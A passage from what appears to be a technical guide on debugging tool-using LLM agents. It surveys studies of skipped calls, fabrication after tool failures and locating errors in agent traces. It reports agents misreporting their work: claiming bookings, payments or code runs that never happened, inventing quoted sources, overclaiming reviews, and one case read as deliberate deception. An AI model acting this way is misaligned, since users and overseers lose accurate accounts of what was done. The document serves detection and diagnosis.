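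|---|---|---|
| "Quote the general terms of sale." | 30 days | 30 days |
| "If a product's own page gives a return period, use it." | 30 days, or a reply that the product page is missing | 14 days |

In history (b), adding the laptop page would be enough to correct the answer. In (d), the page makes no difference until the developer also changes the instruction. After that change, the developer should run the whole system again, including the search, because the new instruction may lead it to fetch the laptop page without the developer adding it. If the assistant still answers "30 days" with both the page and the new instruction in its context, it is ignoring a clear requirement, and the remaining fault is in the model rather than the prompt.

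## Checking the log for steps that were never run

In history (e), the assistant answers as if it had looked up the return period in the policy database, but the lookup never ran. A developer can find this fault by comparing what the reply states or implies with the calls the software executed.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use the term "execution hallucination" for cases where an agent claims to have completed part of a task that it did not perform or did not finish. They divide these errors into choosing a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't fit, and calling a tool with wrong, missing or invented arguments. Neither category covers the simplest case, in which the agent makes no call at all.

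Separating four cases is more useful for diagnosis because each looks different in the log. The shop's assistant replies "30 days" in all four.

| Case | What the shop's log contains |
|---|---|
| No call | No request to the policy database |
| Failed call reported as a success | A valid request, followed by an error or an unusable result |
| Call based on a false assumption | A request for a table that does not exist |
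| Result not used | A valid request and the result "14 days" |

### Skipped calls and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often models skip a necessary tool call and how often they ignore the result of a call. The test has 750 finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate tasks that require a tool. Each tool returns a value that differs from the one a model has probably memorized, so an answer with the returned value shows that the model used the result. The table gives the results for five of the 19 models ranked.

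| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

All the models except Llama-3.1-8B skipped calls more often than they ignored results. Skipped calls are also easier to identify, because a program only has to check whether the log contains a call. Identifying an ignored result requires comparing it with the wording of the answer, and Soni's program and two LLM judges agreed less often on those cases.

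Two other models made no valid tool calls. Some of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave a plausible value. For Mistral 7B, the software that reads the model's output may have failed to recognize its calls. An empty log therefore shows that no call ran, but the model may still have tried to make one.

### Right answers from a datasheet the model never opened

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a case in which a software setting blocked the calls. They work at Infineon, a semiconductor company whose engineers use an LLM agent to extract figures from the datasheets of electronic components. The agent has tools for loading a datasheet, opening its sections, searching the text and extracting tables. The fault appeared while they were testing models for this service:

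1. The software needed each answer in a fixed format, so it added a setting called "output_format" to every request.
2. With Anthropic's models, the setting applied only to the final answer, and the models could use tools before that.
3. The server that ran Qwen, a model with publicly available weights, applied the format from the first piece of text the model wrote. It blocked anything that did not fit, including the marker that begins a tool call.
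4. Qwen could not open the datasheet, so it filled in the answer form without it and invented the source text it was supposed to quote.
5. The values were correct, and the accuracy check passed them all.
6. A person reading the log noticed that Qwen had made no tool calls.

Ye and Lin removed the setting and had the model submit its answer through a tool call instead. After that, Qwen read the datasheets.

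The correct values may have come from Qwen's training, since the datasheets are public, or from the prompt, since a later code review found that the prompt had leaked the graded answers. Either way, passing the check was not evidence that Qwen could extract values from a datasheet it had never seen. Although Qwen invented the source text, changing the setting was enough to make it read the datasheets, so the setting is the more likely cause.

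### Two rules for detecting skipped calls

Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that check the log of any run whose answer has passed the accuracy check:

- **Tool bypass:** the model made no call to any of the tools for navigating the datasheet.
- **Verification skipped:** the model made at least one such call, but never used the text search or the table extractor, the tools it would need to check the value a second time.

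Neither rule uses the answer. The researchers applied both rules to 207 ordinary runs with correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, and neither rule flagged any of them. If the runs were independent, the false alarm rate would be below 1.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the runs repeat the same 25 questions, and counting each question only once raises that limit to about 11 percent.

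Ye and Lin tested whether the rules catch faults by running Claude twice on each of the 25 questions, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools. They then replaced each answer with a correct one so that it would pass the accuracy check. The rules flagged all 50 runs.

This result was certain in advance, because a run without navigation tools cannot contain a navigation call, and the tool-bypass rule flags every run that lacks one. Likewise, the verification rule flags every run without the search and table tools. The experiment confirms that the detector works as designed, but doesn't show what share of real faults it would find.

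The rules also cannot detect a model that uses its tools but reads the wrong text. In another 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the tools returned either nothing or text from a different component's datasheet. The models answered in only eight runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six came from the wrong datasheet. In one of those, Claude copied a row about a motor driver when the question was about the operating temperature of a light sensor. The logs of such runs contain every call the rules look for. The shop's history (b) would also pass, because the assistant ran a search, even though the search returned the page on phones.

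### Failed calls reported as successes

A tool call can also run but return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool whose result never contained the value the model needed. For example, the model had to report an account balance, but the tool returned "#Zx!!". In 14.1 percent of the 688 cases in their main analysis, the model gave what they call a dishonest response, either stating a value that the result did not support or declining for a made-up reason, such as not being allowed to see balances.

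| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | Error | 0% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

The model reported every failure that the software had marked as an error, but often missed unmarked failures. The shop's assistant could likewise miss a failure if the policy database timed out and the connecting software returned an empty result marked "OK".

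*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also finds that agents accept faulty data when they first receive it, before they retry or lose track of the task. A second LLM that checked the agent against the structured tool results reduced fabrication. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt that told the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent.

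The researchers in both studies planted the failures, so they knew what each tool had returned. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in a benchmark of 100 tasks, setting the failed result before the agent writes its report. An evaluator can then check the report against a known failure without working out whether the agent chose the right tool.

### Calls based on false assumptions

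Some calls fail because the agent is wrong about the system it is working in. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied this in agents that repair software. Let φ(a) be the set of conditions that a call a needs, such as the existence of a file, and let s be the state of the system just before the call. The false assumptions are then

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}

and the call is faulty if this set is not empty. In one of their examples, an agent tries to import "env" from a module that contains only "Env".

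In a study of 4,398 runs of one coding agent, 46.6 percent of the failed runs and 32.3 percent of the successful ones contained at least one such call. More than 85 percent of these calls involved files and folders that were not where the agent expected, or unavailable Python modules and names.

The difference between failed and successful runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because failed runs were longer. They averaged about 30 calls, compared with about 16 for successful runs, so they had more opportunities for a mistake. The rates per call are much closer, at 8.2 percent for failed runs and 6.2 percent for successful ones. Almost a third of the successful runs also contained a call with this mistake, so finding one in a log does not show that it caused the failure.

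These calls usually produce an error message, and many agents recover. In the cases Shan and colleagues could follow, recovery took a median of three steps. In 30.3 percent of cases, however, the agent never successfully repeated the call. It continued for a median of 18 more steps and then failed the task. A developer who finds such an error should therefore check whether the agent later completed the same step.

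The researchers also built a detector, StateMirror, that checks a call before it runs. It reads the command or code, lists the conditions the call requires and checks them in the live system without changing anything. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call through. On 2,508 labelled calls, 94 percent of its warnings were correct, and its F1 score of 0.817 implies that it found about 72 percent of the faulty calls. The best LLM judge had an F1 score of about 0.60 and took seconds per call, compared with milliseconds for StateMirror. In a live test on 79 tasks, StateMirror reduced running time by 15.8 percent, but the agent did not solve more tasks, apparently because most of the faulty calls wasted time without affecting whether the task was solved.

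### Comparing the system before and after a run

When a task is supposed to change something, a developer can check whether the change took place. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this with copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The software saves all the records before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then lists the records the agent added, deleted or modified. The run succeeds if this list contains every change the task required and nothing else, apart from changes to fields the evaluators chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

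Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to register a return, and the assistant says it has. The run should add one entry to the table of returns and change the order's status. If the snapshots from before and after the run are identical, the reply is false. If the customer's address has also changed, the run fails even though the return is registered, because nobody asked for that change.

Pysklo and colleagues compare records rather than sequences of calls because an agent can often complete a task in several ways, and a call that looks right may not have had the intended effect. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents that build and modify other agents, also warns that a log entry marked as completed does not prove the final state is correct.

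This method doesn't help with history (e). A lookup only reads the policy database, so the records are the same whether or not it ran. Missing lookups have to be found in the log of calls.

### Reports of work that was never finished

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows otherwise. In AppWorld's simulated apps, false successes made up 75.8 percent of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. LLM judges often miss these failures because they treat confident closing words as evidence that the work is done. A classifier that used the sequence of calls rather than the closing words reached an AUROC of 0.95 on tasks left out of its training data.

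*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, describes an agent that had to book flights on a website and add them to a calendar. The agent clicked the "Pay" button, and the browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited without taking one, then said it could see a message confirming the payment. No such message appeared in any tool result, and a later snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, took no snapshot and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two calendar entries with a reservation number and told the user that the booking was complete.

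A rule that only checks whether the agent clicked "Pay" would pass this run. The call results show that the agent had no evidence for what it reported, but they don't completely rule out that the last click worked. A developer would have to check that in the booking system's records.

The same distinction affects estimates of how common false reports are. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs and found that 37 percent contained at least one unfaithful claim. That includes claims that go beyond the evidence, which aren't necessarily false, as well as claims the evidence contradicts. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated the success of the work. One agent said it had ensured that a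 program's database tables would exist. It had edited the code, but the new routine skipped every command it was supposed to run, and the user got the same errors as before.

Agents also misreport how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because they claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents were more likely to miss planted defects in these runs.

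Rates are much lower when researchers count only cases where a model's claim about its actions does not match the log. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models in simulated customer service. GPT-5's claims about its actions matched its calls in 99 percent of retail conversations and 93 percent of airline ones, while Mistral Large 3's matched in 93 and 79 percent. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action once the customer had confirmed it, then never made the call. Some calls were missing because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the action, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

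### What the log must contain

To separate the four cases, a developer needs the following records for every run:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Each call, with the tool's name and the time | Whether the lookup ran, and whether it ran before the reply |
| The arguments | Whether the call requested the right thing |
| The full result | Whether the agent received what it reports |
| A status for each call | Whether the call succeeded |
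| The settings of the request and the tools on offer | Why a call did not run |

Even when the right call appears in the log, its arguments can show that a report is false. In another run described by Baek and colleagues, an agent emailed a new employee and wrote that the staff handbook was attached. The log contained the call that sent the email, but the call's arguments included no attachment.

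The software that executes the calls must write the log, because a model that invents a result can also invent a status. Sethi and colleagues had the model write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", which was accurate at least 99.7 percent of the time. But they forced the model to make a call, so this figure does not show what a model would write after skipping one.

A status from the software can also be misleading, as the failures marked "OK" in their experiment show. Ye and Lin had a similar problem when a change to the Qwen server made the model repeat a piece of text instead of making a call. Every request still returned the standard web success code because the server had replied. A useful status has to record whether the tool ran and returned a usable value.

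### Why the log does not reveal intent

A log can prove that a report is false, but a false report can have several explanations. The agent may have misread a result, lost track of what it had done, said what the user wanted to hear or deliberately deceived the user. Sethi and colleagues use "dishonest" to describe a response, not to explain why the model gave it.

Even before agents were in wide use, models sometimes claimed to have run steps they hadn't. In 2025, *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, by the research organization Transluce, reported that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code although it had no tool for doing so. The lack of a tool proved that the claims were false but didn't explain why the model made them.

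A model's written reasoning sometimes helps explain why it made a false claim. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, another OpenAI model, to work through code exactly as written and report the result. They argue that when a model does not write out its reasoning, it can be unclear whether such a claim is hallucination, a wish to please the user or deception. In o3-mini's reasoning, they often found what they consider intentional deception. The agent that sent the email without the handbook had noted earlier in its reasoning that it would not be able to attach the file. It therefore knew about the problem at that point, though it may have lost track of it by the time it wrote the email.

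The reasoning may also be missing or incomplete. In one of Ye and Lin's configurations, the software that passed requests to GPT-5.1 discarded the model's reasoning without reporting an error. A developer looking for a skipped step usually doesn't need the reasoning, because the lookup has to run whether the model forgot it or chose to leave it out.

### The shop's missing lookup

For history (e), the developer can write a rule like those of Ye and Lin: before any reply that states a return period, the log must contain a successful call to the policy database, and the result of that call must contain the figure in the reply. The assistant's "30 days" breaks this rule because the log has no such call.

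The developer should then find out why the lookup never ran. The request may not have offered the database as a tool, a setting may have blocked the call, or the software may have failed to recognize the call. If the log rules these out, the model skipped the step. Running the question again with the lookup forced should produce "14 days". If the lookup returns 14 and the assistant still replies "30 days", it is also ignoring the result. If the lookup returns 30, the database is out of date, and the reply would satisfy the rule but still be wrong.

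The rule would also have caught the skipped lookup in February, when "30 days" was still the right answer.

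## Locating the decisive error in an agent's trace

A rule about one required lookup works when the developer knows which step to check. If a team of agents takes 100 steps and gives a wrong answer, the developer has to find the step where the run went wrong. In benchmarks for this task, a diagnoser, usually an LLM judge, receives the trace of a failed run and has to name the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Step accuracy is the share of traces for which it names the exact step in the answer key. Agent accuracy is the share for which it names the right agent, which is easier because one agent often takes many steps.

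### How experts labelled the Who&When traces

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs on real-world questions. Of these, 126 have 5 to 10 steps and come from teams of agents that software assembled for each question. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. Its orchestrator plans the work and gives instructions to other agents, including WebSurfer, which uses a browser, and FileSurfer, which reads files.

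Three experts labeled the traces in three rounds. They first divided the traces among themselves and recorded one agent, one step and a reason for each trace. They also marked the labels they were unsure about, which made up 15 to 30 percent of each expert's total. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any discrepancies. The work took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per trace.

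The experts' written guideline differs from the formal definition of a decisive error. If several agents made mistakes, the experts chose the agent with the most serious one, and then that agent's first mistake. If no agent made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. Nobody corrected the chosen step and ran the system again, so the labels are the experts' predictions of what a correction would have done.

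### Three ways to prompt a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods:

- **Whole trace:** the judge reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge sees the trace up to the first step, then up to the second, and so on. Each time, it decides whether the latest step contains an error, and the first "yes" ends the search.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

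The table gives the original results for GPT-4o when it also received the right answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent, short traces | Right step, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

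The whole-trace method was best at naming the agent, but on short traces it named the right step less often than a random guess would. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty LLMs have in finding details in long texts. A simpler explanation may be that the judge reading the whole trace had to count the steps, because the prompt did not number them. In the step-by-step method, the software kept count.

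Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, repeated the whole-trace test and found that GPT-4o named a step that did not exist in 21 percent of the short traces and 14 percent of the long ones. Numbering the steps raised its step accuracy from 15.3 to 40.5 percent on short traces and from 6.0 to 20.7 percent on long ones, well above what the other two methods had achieved. Miscounting therefore caused much of the poor performance that researchers reported in 2025. Adding the experts' guideline to the prompt helped slightly on long traces and hurt slightly on short ones.

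With the other methods, one wrong decision can end the search in the wrong place. If a step-by-step judge wrongly flags 5 percent of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 23 percent chance of reaching an error at step 30. Binary search through 128 steps takes seven decisions, so a judge that gets each one right 90 percent of the time finds the right step in 48 percent of cases. Step-by-step judging also uses more tokens, about 88,000 per long trace compared with 17,000 for the whole-trace method.

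TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, labels errors in reasoning, planning and execution throughout a trace. According to Ma and colleagues, even strong models that accept long inputs performed poorly on the benchmark.

### Results with newer models

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for newer models on part of Who&When.

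| Model | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces | Right agent, short traces | Right agent, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |

The researchers do not give the size of their test set, but all these percentages fit 63 short traces and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. Opus 5 would then have found the step in 32 of the 63 short traces and 10 of the 28 long ones. With so few long traces, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be from about 21 to 54 percent. Opus 4.8 would have found the step in only one more long trace than Opus 5.

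Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long traces but the wrong step in 13 of those. Knowing the agent still helps whoever has to repair the system, because it narrows the search to that agent's instructions and tools. The agent is also easier to guess in these traces, since they all come from the same small team of agents and WebSurfer made more of the decisive errors than any other.

Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the same kind of prompt, the small models found the right step in 0 to 11 percent of the long traces, compared with 25 to 39 percent for the large models. The paper describes the large models as only modestly better on these traces, which understates the difference.

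### Reading the error from a small model's activations

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the small models' activations contain more information about the error than their answers do. They trained linear probes in the following way:

1. Run each trace through the model and record its activations at the end of every step.
2. Label the step that the experts chose as 1 and every other step as 0.
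3. Train a probe on the rescaled activations to separate the two groups.
4. In a new trace, score every step and name the one with the highest score.

The next table gives the range of step accuracy across the seven models. "Grafting" is an intervention that changes the model's own answer.

| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
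| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They think the models have the information needed to name the step but don't put it in their answers.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled traces and the prompted models were not. A probe can learn patterns in the labels that have little to do with understanding the failure. The decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in the trace, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out, and some agents make more of them than others. A classifier given only the position of each step and the name of the agent would show how much accuracy such patterns can account for, but Zheng and colleagues do not report one. They also trained probes at two places in every layer and do not explain how they chose the one whose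 results they report. If they chose it by its score on the test traces, the reported figures are too high.

This kind of probe can detect a suspicious step but not whether the agents later recovered from it, because the activations at the end of a step reflect only the text up to that point.

Grafting tries to bring the information into the answer. On labelled traces, the researchers first look for "locator" heads, the attention heads that most often focus on the right step when the model is about to answer. They also look for "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model gives. On a new trace, up to five locators vote for the step they focus on most. The software then adds a signal to each writer's output z:

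z ← z + β (‖z_last‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here, v is the direction that makes the winning step number more likely, β sets the strength, and the fraction scales the signal to the size of the layer's combined attention output, z_last. The model then writes its answer as usual. With Qwen 7B on short traces, step accuracy rose from 14.3 percent with the best prompt to 30.2 percent with this signal. The probe reached 47.6 percent.

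Grafting needs no label for the trace it is diagnosing, but the researchers used labels to choose the locators, so the objection about training applies here too. Still, the result shows that some attention heads already identify the right step more often than the model's answer does. A developer who has no labelled traces, or no access to a model's internals, will probably do better by prompting a stronger model. Opus 5 found slightly more errors in short traces than the best probe did.

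### Checking constraints before judging

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, help the judge by checking the trace before it reads it. Their system works in five stages:

1. It converts the log into a standard format.
2. An LLM writes constraints, which are statements that should be true of the run. Some come from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and apply throughout. Others come from the task and what has happened so far.
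3. Each constraint has a guard, which determines the steps it applies to, and an assertion, which must be true at those steps. Code checks the assertion where possible, and an LLM checks the rest.
4. The system records every violation together with the step and the evidence.
5. An LLM judge reads the trace and the violations, and can also use a checklist of questions about nine kinds of failure. It names the first error from which the run never recovered.

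In one example, an agent retrieves product details for a customer and reports that 11 T-shirt options are available. The system writes a constraint that counts the options in the tool's result and compares that count with the agent's. The counts don't match, so the judge receives the violation and the part of the trace that contradicts the agent's answer. The judge may disregard a violation that doesn't explain the failure.

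The researchers labelled 170 failed runs by hand. The next table shows GPT-5's average step accuracy over three attempts, with and without the list of violations.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

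The violations led to about five more correct diagnoses in the retail runs and four in the mixed set, but fewer than one in each of the other two. This may be partly because the retail runs had a written policy from which to write constraints, while the incident and Magentic-One runs had none. *AgentRx* reports a headline average improvement of 75 percent over a modified version of the method from Who&When, but the comparison in the table better isolates the effect of the constraints. That effect also depends on the model. With OpenAI's o3, the violations alone lowered step accuracy on the retail runs from 29.1 to 27.4 percent.

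A list of real violations can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In one run, a database query failed because the service was unreachable, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had written the query. In another, the orchestrator proceeded as if a PDF had downloaded when it had not. The system incorrectly identified the cause as a content filter that blocked the agents much later.

With or without the violations, the system never correctly identified failures in which the agent lacked information it needed from the customer. These made up a third of the retail failures. Barke and colleagues report the same result for invented information, although only one of the 39 retail runs had that label. Constraints written from a policy and a trace can show that the agent broke a rule, but they may not reveal that it was missing information.

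### Disagreement over the right step

The low scores partly reflect doubtful answer keys. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the long Who&When traces and considered the label uncertain in 14. They gave three reasons, which sometimes overlapped:

- In nine traces, the agents made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt contained its own error.
- In five, two agents shared the blame. In one case, the orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
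- In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 matched the label in 53 percent of the traces whose label was certain and 7 percent of the others. Some of that difference may come from the traces, because those with several attempts would be harder to diagnose even if every label were correct.

Barke and colleagues dispute the label on another Who&When trace. The label places the decisive error at step 3, where WebSurfer failed to reach some documents. The orchestrator then gave the job to FileSurfer, which tried to open a nonexistent file at step 33. Barke and colleagues choose step 33 because the agents had recovered from the earlier problem. Ma and colleagues describe what seems to be the same run. They also find no obvious error at step 3, but say it is unclear whether the orchestrator or FileSurfer was responsible for the later error.

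Other disagreements come from different rules for choosing the decisive error. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent responsible for catching it lets it through, they blame the second agent. Suppose the shop's assistant has one agent that searches and another that checks each reply. In history (b), the decisive error would be the search that returned the page on phones under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but the check that approved "30 days" under Chen and colleagues' rule.

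Even with shared rules, people often choose different steps. Chen and colleagues labelled 220 failed runs and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Before discussion, agreement was 0.72 on which agent to choose and 0.64 on which step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes the task as inherently ambiguous in long traces, and uses three independent annotators and a majority vote.

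*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports higher agreement for its labels on coding agents, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. However, both annotators started from the same labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement.

Part of the uncertainty comes from incomplete logs. The Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this prevents a reliable diagnosis in at least 21 percent of the cases. On their own traces, a judge that could search the full record found the right step in 30 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent when it saw only the agents' outputs. Letting it also rerun the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy from 30 to 33 percent.

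Ma and colleagues use reruns to test diagnoses without relying on labels. Their software divides a failed run into its separate attempts, and an LLM proposes a faulty step in each. The software then edits the plan or an instruction at that step and reruns the system from there three times. It accepts the diagnosis if at least two of the three runs succeed. It rejects the diagnosis if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but get hardly any closer to the answer. In one rejected case, the diagnosis was that WebSurfer could not find a file, but it had already opened that file. When told to open the file, it did so, and the run still failed.

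Of 234 proposed diagnoses in three sets of Magentic-One runs, 49 passed, 16 received partial support and 46 failed. The remaining 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. A pass does not prove that the diagnosis was correct, because the LLM that wrote the edits had the right answer, and an edit might have helped the agents in some way unrelated to the suspected fault. The researchers also compared each rerun only with the original failure, so it is unclear how many runs would have succeeded on a second try without an edit.

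### Planting a fault at a known step

Researchers can avoid the argument over labels by creating the fault themselves. Pothuru and colleagues corrupted one search, then tested whether several diagnosers could find it in the runs that failed. The agent continued from the corrupted search, so the later steps are its real reactions to the fault.

One of their questions asks for the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. The first search shows that Husodo was born in Indonesia, the second that the other country is East Timor, and the third that its president is Francisco Guterres.

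The coverage rule measures how much of the final answer appears in each search's results and selects the earliest search whose results contain too little of it. It scored 0.91 for faults in the first search and 0.00 for faults in later ones. In this example, it checks for "Francisco Guterres" in passages about Husodo's birthplace. The name would not normally be there even if every search had worked, so the rule selects the first search. The 0.91 is therefore no evidence that the rule can locate faults, and always selecting the first search would have scored 1.00 on first-search faults.

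The faults in that experiment were fairly visible, such as empty or irrelevant results. In a second experiment, the researchers changed a single fact in otherwise relevant passages. They compared the coverage rule with three other methods:

- An LLM judge reads the trace and names the earliest search that went wrong.
- Single-step repair repeats one search on the original documents, leaves the other searches as they were and makes the model answer again. It starts with the first search and names the first one whose repair produces the right answer.
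- Regeneration makes the same repair but lets the agent redo everything after it.

The table shows how often each method named the right search in failed runs.

| Diagnoser | Fault in search 1 (91 runs) | Fault in search 2 (51 runs) | Fault in search 3 (35 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Single-step repair | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
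| Regeneration | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

Regeneration probably does so badly on the second search because it starts by repeating the first search, although nothing was wrong with it. The agent then redoes the second search on the original documents, so the altered fact disappears and the answer comes out right. The method therefore identifies the first search as the source of the error, but a successful regeneration shows only that the fault lay at that step or later. Testing the last search first would avoid this particular mistake.

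Single-step repair has the opposite weakness. If the altered fact led the agent to ask the wrong question in its next search, repairing only the original step leaves that question in place, and the answer may stay wrong. Repairing a later search can then restore the correct answer, in which case the method mistakes a consequence of the fault for its cause.

The difference between 0.59 and 0.49 is too small to show that single-step repair is better than the judge. Of the 51 runs, repair was right and the judge wrong in 11, while the reverse was true in 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Single-step repair also used about 45 percent more tokens per correct diagnosis. All four methods were given the correct answer to the question, which a developer investigating a live system may not have. The columns cover different sets of questions, so they don't show how the difficulty changes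 as the fault moves later in the same run.

In the Husodo example, the researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, and the agent failed to name the president. The coverage rule and regeneration identified the first search as the error, the judge identified the third, and only single-step repair correctly identified the second.

A run with a planted fault can fail for some other reason. The agents still answered correctly in about 70 percent of the runs with an altered fact in the first or second search, often because a later search could find the correct information. The researchers did not check how often a run fails when they stop and resume it without changing anything. If 10 percent of those unchanged runs failed, that failure rate would account for about a third of the 91 failures in the first column.

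### Clues left by planted faults

Planted faults can also be too easy to recognize. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed traces. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's developers start with successful runs, insert an error into each, and keep only those that then fail.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether a diagnoser can find these errors without comparing steps. They trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of a single step. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, it found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8 percent of the runs. In 3,276 runs of another agent, the classifier found 95.2 percent of the errors. It gave the most weight to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". A real diagnosis would often require comparing steps. In one game, the agent writes that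 a book is ready to be placed, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book.

The text-game traces contained an even simpler clue, because the software stopped recording the agent's reasoning after inserting the error. The last step with reasoning was therefore the faulty one in 310 of 311 traces. Four judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels each scored at least 99.7 percent. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points, so the clue mainly affects judges trained on such data.

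Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. The next table shows how often four methods found the first faulty step.

| Method | All 163 failures | 55 natural failures | 108 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-8B activations | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
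| Classifier that sees one step | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 have the same overall score, but GPT-4.1 is much better on natural failures. Planted errors make up 66 percent of the test set, and if they made up less than 63 percent, the probe would lose first place to DeepSeek. The type of task may explain some of these differences, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other work. Among the 68 failures of one task type, the gaps between planted and natural errors were much smaller and could be due to chance. Even so, a developer should not choose a diagnoser by an overall score that combines planted and natural errors.

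### Planted faults in documents and prompts

Finding the right step may still leave the cause unclear. If the shop's diagnoser identifies the search in history (c) as the faulty step, the developer has to find out whether the new laptop page was missing or the retriever failed to return it.

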